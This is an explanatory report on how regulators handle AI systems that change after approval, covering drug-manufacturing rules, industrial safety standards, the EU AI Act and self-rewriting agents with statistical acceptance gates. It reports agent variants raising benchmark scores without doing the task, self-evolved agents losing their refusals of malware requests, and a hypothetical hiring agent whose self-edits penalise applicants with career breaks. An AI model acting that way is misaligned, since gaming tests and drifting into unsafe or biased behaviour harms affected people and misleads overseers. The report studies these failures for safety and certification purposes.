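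The test images must represent every relevant subgroup, in numbers large enough for "adequate statistical confidence", but the draft doesn't specify how many. If the model catches 192 of 200 cracked vials (96%), the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is about 92.3%, just above the pass mark. With the same rate on 50 vials, the lower bound would be about 86.5%. Three vial sizes and four kinds of defect make 12 subgroups, so 200 examples of each would require 2,400 defective vials, which a well-run factory may take a long time to produce. The draft discourages generating test data, for example with generative AI, and asks for a full justification if it is done.

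The company must also keep the test images away from the people who train the model. If a small company can't keep the people who handle test data separate from those who train the model, an employee who may have seen the test data can work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't. A vial used in training normally can't be used in the final test, even in a new photograph.

During testing, the system records which features led to each decision, perhaps as a heat map over the image. A reviewer can then check that the model based its decision on a crack in the vial and not on a smudge on the lens. Where the model's confidence is very low, the company should consider having it return "undecided" so that a person would inspect the vial.

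### When a person checks the answers

The draft allows generative AI in non-critical uses if qualified, trained staff take responsibility for checking that its outputs suit the purpose. For instance, a language model could summarise old maintenance reports for an engineer. This permission does not cover critical work, even if somebody reviews every output.

A company that uses a static, deterministic model in critical work may test it less if a person makes the final decision. The company must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output.

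Reviewers who check every output can still miss a pattern across outputs. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool graded the seriousness of manufacturing incidents. Quality staff approved each grade, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari's team compared several months of results by site, one site had only low and medium grades, though some of its incidents should have been graded high risk. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing plant, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find words such as "sterile", it treated the incident as minor.

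The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site missing from its training data. Bhandari's account is a single case from a consultant who sells this kind of advice, but the mechanism is plausible because no reviewer had a reason to reject any particular grade.

Drapeau would test whether reviewers can spot specific failures, such as an invented reference, under realistic time pressure. Each reviewer would be qualified for one task on one version of one system, so a supplier's update could require rechecking the reviewer as well as the software. He also reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a manufacturer a warning letter for using AI-generated specifications and production records that its quality unit had not adequately reviewed.

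### The draft after consultation

No final text of the annex has appeared, so its exclusions are not yet in force. In February, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 public comments and expected to publish by the end of the year. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting of its data steering group, gave early 2027 as the publication date. Bhandari wrote on 4 November that the annex was still a consultation draft.

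These rules may change. Industry associations asked EMA to allow generative AI in critical uses under a strong risk-based framework. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said in Bioprocess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters would decide whether to classify models by their effect on quality and patients instead of by whether they are deterministic.

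EMA held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July. EMA's questions to experts, published in *Good manufacturing practice*, include how a company could validate an adaptive model, how guardrails could stay effective while the model behind them changes, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that regulators are seriously reconsidering the exclusion, though he says this is his own reading.

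### "Not recommended" in industrial safety

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, such as a controller that shuts a valve when pressure gets too high. It grades these systems from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, according to how severe and likely the harm would be. For a system in continuous use, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 fewer than one in 100 million.

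The standard also grades software techniques at each level in tables. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) reports that the 2010 edition marks both "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration" as not recommended (NR) from SIL 2 to SIL 4. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) reports that AI fault correction is "neither recommended nor not recommended" at SIL 1. The European railway software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 has since replaced, was stricter and marked both techniques NR from SIL 1 upwards.

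A developer can still use a technique rated NR, but has to set out the reasons during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement. This means persuading the assessor to accept something the standard advises against, usually with few precedents to cite.

It is also unclear how much of modern AI these entries cover. Dynamic reconfiguration originally meant recovering from a fault, for example by moving a failed processor's tasks to the controller's other processors. AI fault correction meant using AI to repair the control system's own errors, and the standard's explanatory part calls AI "very efficient" at supporting this work. Braband, of Siemens's rail business, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, argue that AI built in to perform the control function is a feature, not a reaction to a fault. By contrast, *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*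 (2020) treats repeated learning as dynamic reconfiguration and concludes that current standards don't permit it.

Braband and Schäbe have the better reading of the original meaning, but it helps developers only a little because the standard still requires predictable behaviour. They propose to make AI statistically predictable by counting its errors as random failures and giving the AI part of the system's failure budget.

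SIL 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so that budget is small. Suppose the AI gets half of it and decides once a second whether a worker's hand is inside a press. If every wrong answer were dangerous, it could make only one mistake in about 7 billion decisions. Operating experience cannot easily prove that a system meets such a limit. Braband and Schäbe put the requirement for SIL 4 at 300 million hours without a failure, which would take one machine about 34,000 years.

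*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that fixed rules linking each SIL to a set of techniques hardly work for machine learning. It recommends a separate safety case for each system, which it calls an assurance case. Wilkinson and colleagues came to much the same conclusion about adaptive flight controllers.

Newer standards work has not clearly relaxed the tables. ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, in 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report separates AI that existing safety standards can handle from AI that needs additional methods or has no adequate methods yet. But technical reports are only informative, as Becker and colleagues explain, so this one can't override an NR. Voting on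 a draft third edition of the software part of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), closed in May 2025, and publication is listed for September 2026. None of the draft's eight main clauses is devoted to AI, so any change of position would probably be in the annexes, which include the technique tables.

### The same answer on different glass

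Excluding changing software makes it easier to investigate defects. Drug companies keep a record of how they made each batch. If a hospital finds a cracked vial a year later, an investigator can run the vial's stored image through the archived model and get the original answer. If the model had been learning, the version that passed vial 4,000 might no longer have existed by vial 90,000. A model with random outputs might now reject the same image, and the investigator would not know why the model had accepted it before.

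When outputs are random, an operator may also be tempted to resubmit a rejected image until it passes. If a model has a 10% chance of accepting a cracked vial each time it examines the image, submitting the image ten times gives a 65% chance of at least one pass.

Suppose the factory changes its glass supplier. The new vials reflect light differently, so cracks look fainter. The frozen model used to catch 96% of cracked vials but now catches 85%, and it still rejects 0.5% of sound ones. For a batch of 100,000 vials, 100 of them cracked, the results would be roughly as follows.

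| | Old glass | New glass |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked vials caught | 96 | 85 |
| Cracked vials missed | 4 | 15 |
| Sound vials rejected | 500 | 500 |
| Total rejected | 596 | 585 |

Nearly four times as many cracked vials pass inspection, but the number of rejects falls by only 11, which is well within the normal variation between batches. The model is still deterministic, so if the investigator reruns the 15 missed images, it will miss all 15 again.

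This is the main weakness of determinism as a test of safety. A tester can check UpDoc's dosing rules, which are also deterministic, by calculating the correct dose, but no formula gives the correct answer for a photograph of a vial. The repeatability also applies only to identical images. If the vial turns slightly before the camera takes another picture, the input changes and the answer may change too.

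The draft requires change control for "any change to physical objects the model is using as input", which includes the new glass. The company must therefore assess the new vials and either retest the model or fully justify not doing so. It would be harder to catch a supplier that altered its glass without telling anyone, but the draft also requires regular monitoring of the model's performance and of drift in its inputs. The company could track the brightness of the images, or send 100 vials with known cracks down the line every week. If the model caught only 85% of the cracks, the company would expect 15 misses instead of four, which is much easier to notice than 11 fewer rejects in a batch.

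A model that learned on the line would not necessarily perform better. It would need labels showing which vials were cracked, and nobody re-examines most of the vials it accepts. Without them, it might adapt to the new glass by learning to treat faint cracks as normal. It is safer to put inspectors back on the line while engineers retrain the model on the new glass, test it and install it as a new frozen version. This takes time, but the company knows which model inspected each batch.

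The case against random outputs is weaker. A company could store the random numbers the model used with each image, so that an investigator could reproduce the decision in a well-controlled system. It could also forbid operators from resubmitting rejected images. A model that unpredictably missed one crack in 10,000 would protect patients far better than one that reliably missed the same 15 in every 100. Drapeau adds that drug factories already manage variable components, including their own staff, by setting limits and monitoring performance.

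But his analysis shows that language models would have trouble with the draft even if the drafters dropped the word "deterministic". A company that didn't assemble the training data can't prove that its test cases were absent from it. The model's account of its reasons may not describe how it reached the answer, and a high probability for its next word doesn't mean the statement is true. If a supplier hosts the model, the company may not be able to freeze it.

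## The EU AI Act's test of substantial modification

The EU's AI Act is more permissive than the draft rules for drug factories, which prohibit critical work from using software that keeps changing. Under the Act, a company may sell a high-risk AI system that keeps changing, but it must describe the changes in advance. Changes it did not describe can make the system legally new.

The Act's high-risk category includes AI in some products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, and the sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. (Aviation has its own law.)

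### When a changed system counts as new

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider, normally the company that develops it, must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, called notified bodies. The provider of a recruitment agent carries out the assessment itself, so it can lawfully sell the agent with its own declaration and no outside certificate.

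Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. In outline, for a change made after the system is on the market:

substantial modification = not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment AND (compliance affected OR intended purpose changed)

An AI system that has been substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, points out that under the EU's general product rules the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

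Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, whether the modified system is supplied to other customers or stays with its current user. The Blue Guide leaves this point unclear for an installed agent whose behavior drifts.

The same article exempts changes to systems that "continue to learn" after sale if the provider determined those changes, and their effect on performance, at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This is the nearest EU equivalent of the FDA's change control plan, but nobody outside the company reviews the plan for a recruitment agent before sale. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment, since a broad one leaves fewer later changes to reassess.

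For systems that keep learning, Article 15(4) also requires the provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The provider must deal with any such feedback loops that remain.

### What applies now

Most of this system is not yet in operation. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

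| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Definitions, most of the banned practices, staff AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most remaining rules, and the start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

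In practice, enforcement can begin only in countries that have set up their market surveillance authority (Data Protection Report, 2026, a legal blog).

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the high-risk classification, the technical requirements and the duties of providers. Articles 15 and 25 therefore do not apply yet. Article 43 is in Section 5, which the EU did not postpone, so the rule on reassessment formally applies already. It has almost no practical effect yet, because no recruitment agent will have to meet the high-risk requirements before December 2027.

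Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect come under them only once their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An earlier recital, an explanatory note preceding the Act's articles, treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A provider might therefore hurry to launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone, but an agent that redesigns itself in January 2028 could lose its exemption.

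Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. They are on its list of planned documents, reproduced in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. CERRE still called them forthcoming in June 2026, and the Commission does not seem to have published them since.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address a related question. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats agents that coordinate linked actions as one system if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. A provider couldn't avoid the rules by splitting its recruitment agent into a document reader, a scorer and an email writer. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

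### Who answers for the change

Under Article 25, a customer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. In CERRE's main example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. The retailer has probably made a new high-risk system and would have to assess it.

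The original provider must then supply information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The Digital Omnibus added fines for breaching this duty. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the original provider about the change, so the provider may not know that anyone needs its help.

Article 25 also covers a company that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for example by building a CV-ranking tool on a general chatbot. It is less clear whether the article applies when HR staff merely ask a general assistant to compare candidates. CERRE imagines an assistant with tools and planning abilities that starts contributing to hiring decisions though no one deployed it for that purpose. It concludes that Article 25 is "not well-suited" to a purpose that emerges from the software's own behaviour.

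The article assigns responsibility to distributors, importers, deployers (the organisations that use a system) and other third parties, but an agent is none of these. If an agent modifies itself, somebody has to decide whether the company that built in the ability or the customer that switched it on is responsible for the change.

### The agent calls a tool on its list

Suppose a software company sells a retailer an agent that reads applications for shop and warehouse jobs, ranks the applicants, books interviews and drafts rejections. Nannini and colleagues classify such agents as high-risk. The documentation lists six permitted tools, including a register of forklift licences. Eight months after installation, the agent consults the register for the first time.

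The test applies only to "a change to an AI system". When a system follows a new sequence of steps, its code, prompts, model and list of tools stay the same, so there is no change to assess. If someone argued that the new sequence was a change, the provider could answer that it had foreseen the use of the tool involved.

A lawyer for a rejected applicant might reply that foreseeing a tool is different from foreseeing its effects. Perhaps the register omits licences issued abroad, so the agent ranks their holders lower. That looks more like a flaw in the original assessment than a modification. The provider would still have to correct it under its duties to manage risk and monitor the system after sale, but the first use of the register wouldn't trigger a new assessment.

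Changes inside the tool are harder to classify. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The maker of the scoring system recalibrates it under a plan it declared in advance. The alarm may now work less well, although nobody has changed it and neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The same could happen to the recruitment agent if the forklift register's operator began to record expired licences differently.

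### The agent adopts a tool nobody listed

Now suppose the agent can't confirm an applicant's work history. It searches the web, finds a service that compiles profiles from social media, writes code to connect to it and saves that code as a tool.

"Not foreseen or planned" seems to describe this well, but the provider's documentation might allow the agent to use "any suitable online service". It's debatable whether so broad a phrase counts as foresight, but it probably shouldn't, because a provider that can't name a tool can't have assessed the data it returns. A provider that permitted a narrow class of tools, such as read-only registers of qualifications, and tested several of them would have a much better case for foresight.

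The outcome also depends on whether the tool affects compliance. An unlisted time-zone converter would hardly affect it, but a social-media service gives the agent a new kind of personal data, perhaps including an applicant's religion or health, which is relevant to the requirements for data and risk management. CERRE's list of changes that may alter a system's risks includes external tools and additional data sources.

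The phrase "a change to an AI system" is hard to apply here too. If the agent visited the service once through a web browser and saved nothing, the product would be the same afterwards. If only lasting alterations counted as changes, the test would cover the saved connection but not the single visit, even though the applicant could lose the job in either case.

Relying on a changed purpose instead would be difficult, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An agent that began assessing current staff would be working outside that purpose, but wouldn't obviously have changed it.

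### The agent rewrites its ranking procedure

In the last case, the agent reads the retailer's hiring records every month and edits its own ranking instructions. It finds that recruiters have hired few people with a career break longer than a year, so it adds an instruction to favour continuous employment. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the shortlist has 200 places.

| Applicants | Shortlisted before | Shortlisted after |
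|---|---|---|
| 800 without a career break | 160 (20%) | 184 (23%) |
| 200 with a career break | 40 (20%) | 16 (8%) |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

The shortlist is as long as before, so a manager who only counts names won't notice the change. If recruiters hire one in eight shortlisted candidates from each group, they now hire two people with career breaks instead of five. The next month's records will seem to support the agent's new instruction because they show fewer such hires, even though recruiters hired shortlisted candidates with and without breaks at the same rate. Article 15(4) is meant to control this feedback loop. Women take more career breaks than men to care for children, so the instruction may also discriminate by sex.

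The provider could hardly deny that this change affects compliance. Its best defence is that it had "pre-determined" the change, which depends on what that word requires. Article 43(4) refers to changes to the system *and its performance*, and documenting that the agent may revise its rankings determines neither, although a generous reading would accept it as enough. CERRE likewise thinks that learning is exempt only while it stays within the limits set in the risk assessment.

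A provider could set such limits by letting the agent change each of five scoring weights by up to ten percentage points, and by requiring a test before a new version is installed. On a protected set of old applications, the shortlisting rates of the groups the provider monitors would have to stay within two points of each other. The career-break instruction creates a 15-point gap, so it would fail this test if the provider monitored people with career breaks.

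It is also debatable whether an agent with a frozen model "continues to learn". The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a rewritten procedure. But it also lists a change of "software architecture" among the changes that can make a system new. An agent that adjusts its weights might therefore qualify for the exemption, while one that adds a second agent to conduct interviews might not. A provider that lost this argument could still rely on Article 3(23), which does not count a change the provider had foreseen or planned as a substantial modification, whether or not the system learns.

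Lawyers and philosophers also differ over how large an effect has to be. CERRE proposes guidance that would make the test whether performance is "significantly affected" and would exclude routine updates. The Act's definition does not include the word "significantly". Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, sets a stricter test, under which a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, the commitments that define what it means to work properly, and the degree to which it meets them. He describes a hospital triage system whose maker retrained it nightly for about a month and added fairness constraints. Its accuracy stayed stable, but many clinicians no longer considered it the same system. By his test they were right, unless the maker had planned for those changes.

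Taken literally, Ferrario's test would make even a small unplanned improvement produce a new system, which would discourage providers from fixing things. CERRE's approach has the opposite weakness, because many small updates can add up to a large change. It suggests that the Commission consider periodic reviews of accumulated updates, though it worries about the burden. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and such companies update their software constantly.)

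If twelve retailers bought the self-rewriting agent, each copy would learn from different recruiters, and after a year there could be twelve different ranking procedures. Ferrario argues that the Act itself has no test for whether two versions running at the same time count as one system. Without such a test, it is unclear how far evidence from one retailer's copy applies to another's.

### Can a changing agent comply at all?

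Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably "cannot currently satisfy" the Act's essential requirements. A provider that can't tell how its agent's behaviour has changed can't show that the change stayed within what it assessed. They do not say this of every high-risk agent, and they set out a twelve-step route to compliance that depends on an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Where an agent changes because its memory fills up, they want that memory to be bounded, auditable and erasable.

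In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) put more of the blame on the law, arguing that the Act rests on tacit assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. One of their examples is an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. If the setting matters that much, an assessment made before sale may reveal little about how the system will perform for the next customer, even if nobody modifies it.

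CERRE's reading of the learning exemption partly answers both. If a provider records every rewrite, keeps each within declared limits and tests it before use, the drift is traceable and the boundaries are clear. An agent built that way could probably comply, though it would have less freedom to adapt than its makers might want. These measures do not help with an agent whose behaviour changes with each new website it reads.

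The claim that these agents "cannot currently satisfy" the requirements has little legal effect for now, because the requirements do not yet apply to them. But providers have little guidance on how to meet them. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission's help desk called its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

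The Digital Omnibus mentions agents once, in a list of codes that describe what notified bodies are competent to assess. "Agentic AI" shares a code with other "emerging AI technologies". The code may help authorities check a notified body's expertise, but it doesn't specify what evidence the body should demand.

### Limiting tools and permissions in Singapore and the United States

Some authorities focus on what an agent can do, which avoids the question of whether it is still the same system. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority advises against letting an agent combine untrusted input, sensitive data and actions that affect people without human oversight. The recruitment agent combines all three. It reads strangers' CVs, which could contain hidden instructions, and it can send rejections by itself.

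Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The authority asks organisations to limit risks before deployment by choosing suitable tasks and giving each agent only the tools and data it needs. It also recommends that every agent have an identity traceable to a responsible person or department, and that a human approve significant steps such as irreversible actions. The framework is voluntary, and organisations do not receive a certificate for following it.

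In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents, including how to restrict and monitor their access to the systems around them, and the following month it announced an initiative on agent standards. In a concept paper from the same period, NIST asks how an organisation can apply "least privilege", the rule that software gets only the access its task requires, when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. These are requests for advice and plans for voluntary standards, and NIST does not certify agents under them.

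Least privilege would resolve the case of the social-media service. If ordinary software outside the model blocked every connection that wasn't on the list, the agent could not adopt the service, and there would be no need to decide whether the provider had foreseen it. Blocking connections would not stop the agent from changing the ranking instructions, because it needs no new tool or data to do so. The provider would have to make the file that contains them read-only or require a person to approve each edit.

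## Agents that rewrite their own workflows

Making a recruitment agent's instructions read-only blocks good rewrites as well as bad ones. Researchers have built agents that can rewrite themselves, and some researchers have designed tests that each change must pass before it takes effect.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a simple coding agent. It consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model stayed frozen throughout, but the agent could edit the code around it, including its prompts, its tools and the order in which it worked. On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, each round went like this:

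1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours high scorers with few working offspring, but weak agents also have a chance.
2. A second language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
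5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The useful changes were fairly mundane. One let the agent replace a single passage instead of rewriting the whole file, and another made it try again if its solution was empty or changed only the tests. In a side experiment, some variants raised their scores without doing the intended task.

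When the researchers kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, the best score on SWE-bench was 23%. Scores fell twice along the winning agent's line of descent, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have kept the researchers from reaching it. This is a good reason to keep poor variants in a laboratory, but not to let them handle a hospital's orders. A company could search freely offline, pick a winner and submit it for approval as an ordinary new release. An agent that adopts its own rewrites while in service is harder to certify.

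Even in the laboratory, the score an agent earns during the search can overstate its performance. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the smaller set was probably not much easier. More likely, picking the highest scorer from many variants favored one that got lucky on those 50 tasks, as happens when medical device makers reuse test patients.

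Newer systems can change more of themselves. The 2025 system couldn't alter its procedure for proposing improvements, which humans had written. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. The new system improved about as much as its predecessor on Polyglot, and it also got better at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for training robots. It gave itself a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance, and these improvements still helped when the researchers moved it to grading mathematics solutions. The tests that scored it stayed fixed, and the rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed in the main experiments.

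*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two more self-modifying systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. This makes it much harder for an authority to certify, because there may be no time to test a change before the agent uses it.

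### Better at coding, worse at refusing

All these systems are designed to score higher on some task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked how this self-improvement affects safety. They studied four parts of an agent that can evolve: its model, memory, tools and workflow. For memory and workflow, they asked the agent to write harmful code before and after it had improved itself on ordinary programming tasks.

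| Part that evolved | Refused before | Refused after | Harmful request succeeded before | Harmful request succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The memory agent had spent three rounds fixing ordinary bugs and writing down strategies that worked. Its model was frozen, and the researchers had not given it harmful examples. They suspect it relied too heavily on past experience. Telling it to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below its starting rate.

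In the workflow experiment, a search program spent 20 rounds looking for a better way to organise the work. The winning workflow, which looked harmless, generated three solutions and combined them into one answer in a further step. That step tended to favour more detailed solutions, which were more dangerous when the request was for malware.

The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved well until about round 60. Shortly before then, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds please customers. An inspector at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, which is a problem for any scheme of periodic checks.

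Model evolution was more gradual. Models became steadily less safe as they trained on tasks they had made up themselves. A computer-use agent that trained on its own failures stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

To test tool-building, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and might lead the agent to build a tool, and the second was similar but carried a security risk. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In a separate test, agents decided whether to adopt public software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The best model rejected 7.28% of the projects, and 69% when explicitly asked to check for danger.

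The tool results have no baseline from before the agents evolved, so they show that agents build unsafe tools but not that evolution made them worse. The two rows of the table also come from different models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and I would expect different rates today. The important finding for certification is that the new workflow was better at coding but not safer, so a test that measured only coding skill could have accepted it.

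### Certifying the gate

Makers can't list in advance every change such an agent will make, so an FDA-style change control plan doesn't fit directly. But an authority could approve a starting version, the parts that may change, and a test, called the gate, that every self-made change must pass before the agent uses it. For the medication agent, the model might stay frozen while the agent proposes edits to its prompts and tools.

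The gate has to account for the number of changes it will test. As with device updates under the FDA's plans, a test that wrongly accepts 5% of bad changes will let through at least one of 20 about 64% of the time. An agent could propose that many in a night, while a human team might take years.

The remedy is to fix a total error budget and spend a little of it on each test. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give several ways to divide it. One allows the *k*-th variant a false-acceptance rate of

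α = 0.05 × 6/(π²k²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the allowances for all possible variants add up to exactly 0.05. The chance that at least one bad variant ever passes can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so it stays at or below 5% however many variants the agent proposes. The tests don't have to be independent, but each test's chance of passing a bad variant must stay within its allowance, given everything that happened before it. The count *k* must include variants that failed.

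Stricter tests need more evidence. Suppose both versions attempt the same tasks, each scored between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues give a number of test cases that is enough to detect a true gain *g* with probability 1 − β:

n = (2/g²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

For a gain of five percentage points and a 90% chance of detecting it, the numbers are as follows.

| Variant | Allowed false-acceptance rate | Sufficient test cases |
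|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.030 | 9,200 |
| 2nd | 0.0076 | 11,100 |
| 10th | 0.0003 | 15,200 |
| 100th | 0.000003 | 20,700 |

The tenth test is 100 times stricter than the first but needs only about two-thirds more cases. Most of the expense comes from the size of the gain. An improvement half as large needs four times as many cases, at any strictness. (These are safe figures for a simple test, and a sharper one could manage with fewer.)

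The required numbers of test cases are still large. SWE-bench's human-checked version has 500 tasks, and running 60 of them cost about $350 in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. At that price, running 15,200 cases would cost about $89,000 for the new version alone. A hospital ward with 200 medication requests a day would need 76 days to supply that many new cases, so an agent that can rewrite itself every night would adopt a change only four or five times a year, no faster than an ordinary software team.

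If the agent can't get more cases, the gate rejects more good changes as its test gets stricter. Wu and colleagues used a simple model with a true gain of 0.10 and at most 512 observations to calculate how often their test would accept the improvement. The rate was 28.7% at the usual 5% level. At the stricter level for a tenth variant, under a slightly different division of the budget, it was 4.6%, and no test could have accepted the improvement more than 14.6% of the time.

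A maker might then ask for a new error budget every year. That may be reasonable, but the guarantee would cover each year separately. With a 5% budget per year, the chance of at least one bad acceptance in a decade could reach about 40% if the years are independent.

### Looking at the results early

The table assumes that the tester fixes the number of cases in advance and looks at the result once. A self-improving agent is more likely to check its results as they come in and stop when they look good. With an ordinary test, this raises the false-acceptance rate, because each check gives a bad variant another chance to pass by luck.

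Anytime-valid tests allow such checking by working like a betting game. The tester starts with $1 of imaginary money and, before each case, bets a quarter of the current total that the new version will beat the old one. The money grows by 25% if only the new version succeeds, shrinks by 25% if only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. If the new version is no better, the tester can't expect to make money.

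Ville's inequality states that in a game that doesn't favour the player, the chance that $1 ever grows to $M is at most 1/M. To see why, imagine many players who each start with $1 and stop on reaching $M. Their average wealth can't rise above $1, and nobody's wealth can fall below zero. If more than one in M players reached $M, their winnings alone would push the average above $1.

The gate accepts a variant once the money reaches 1/α, and the tester may check the total after every case. The threshold is about $33 for the first variant and about $3,290 for the tenth. Suppose the two versions differ on 80 cases, with the new version winning 60 and the old one 20. The money is then 1.25⁶⁰ × 0.75²⁰, or about $2,070. That would be more than enough to accept the first variant, but the tenth would need more cases.

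### An agent that issues certificates

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds tests of this kind into a complete system. Sengupta works at JPMorgan Chase, but the paper is not an official product of the bank's research department. The language model never changes, but the agent can shift its preferences among a set of short strategy instructions and edit its prompt, tool definitions, memory and step limits. Controllers outside the agent's own operation decide which changes to accept.

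For a proposed edit to the prompt or step limits, the main gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It calculates a cautious lower estimate of the gain and admits the edit only if that estimate clears a set threshold. Otherwise, the old version stays. Every round produces a certificate that records the decision and how much of the error budget it used. Sengupta points out that one obvious formula for dividing the budget would exceed the total by about 69%.

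The theorems behind the certificate bound the chance of ever accepting a bad edit, but they assume that each test remains valid as the agent changes. An edit can change the requests the agent receives. If the hospital's agent stops querying vague orders, for example, doctors may start writing vaguer ones, and last month's requests will no longer be a fair test. Sengupta's gate subtracts a correction for this effect, but someone has to supply a number for how strongly edits change the agent's environment, and no proven method exists for estimating it while the agent runs. Sengupta leaves it as an open conjecture whether the guarantee holds under this kind of feedback.

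The experiments also provide little evidence about this gate. When Sengupta ran the gate alone, it accepted no edits, yet the agent solved 36 of 52 software tasks, compared with 29 in the control run with the same configuration. That seven-task difference was luck, and it is larger than the five-task gain Sengupta reports for the full system on the same model. The full system ran with this gate switched off because one round of the gate took about 90 minutes.

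### How strict should a gate be?

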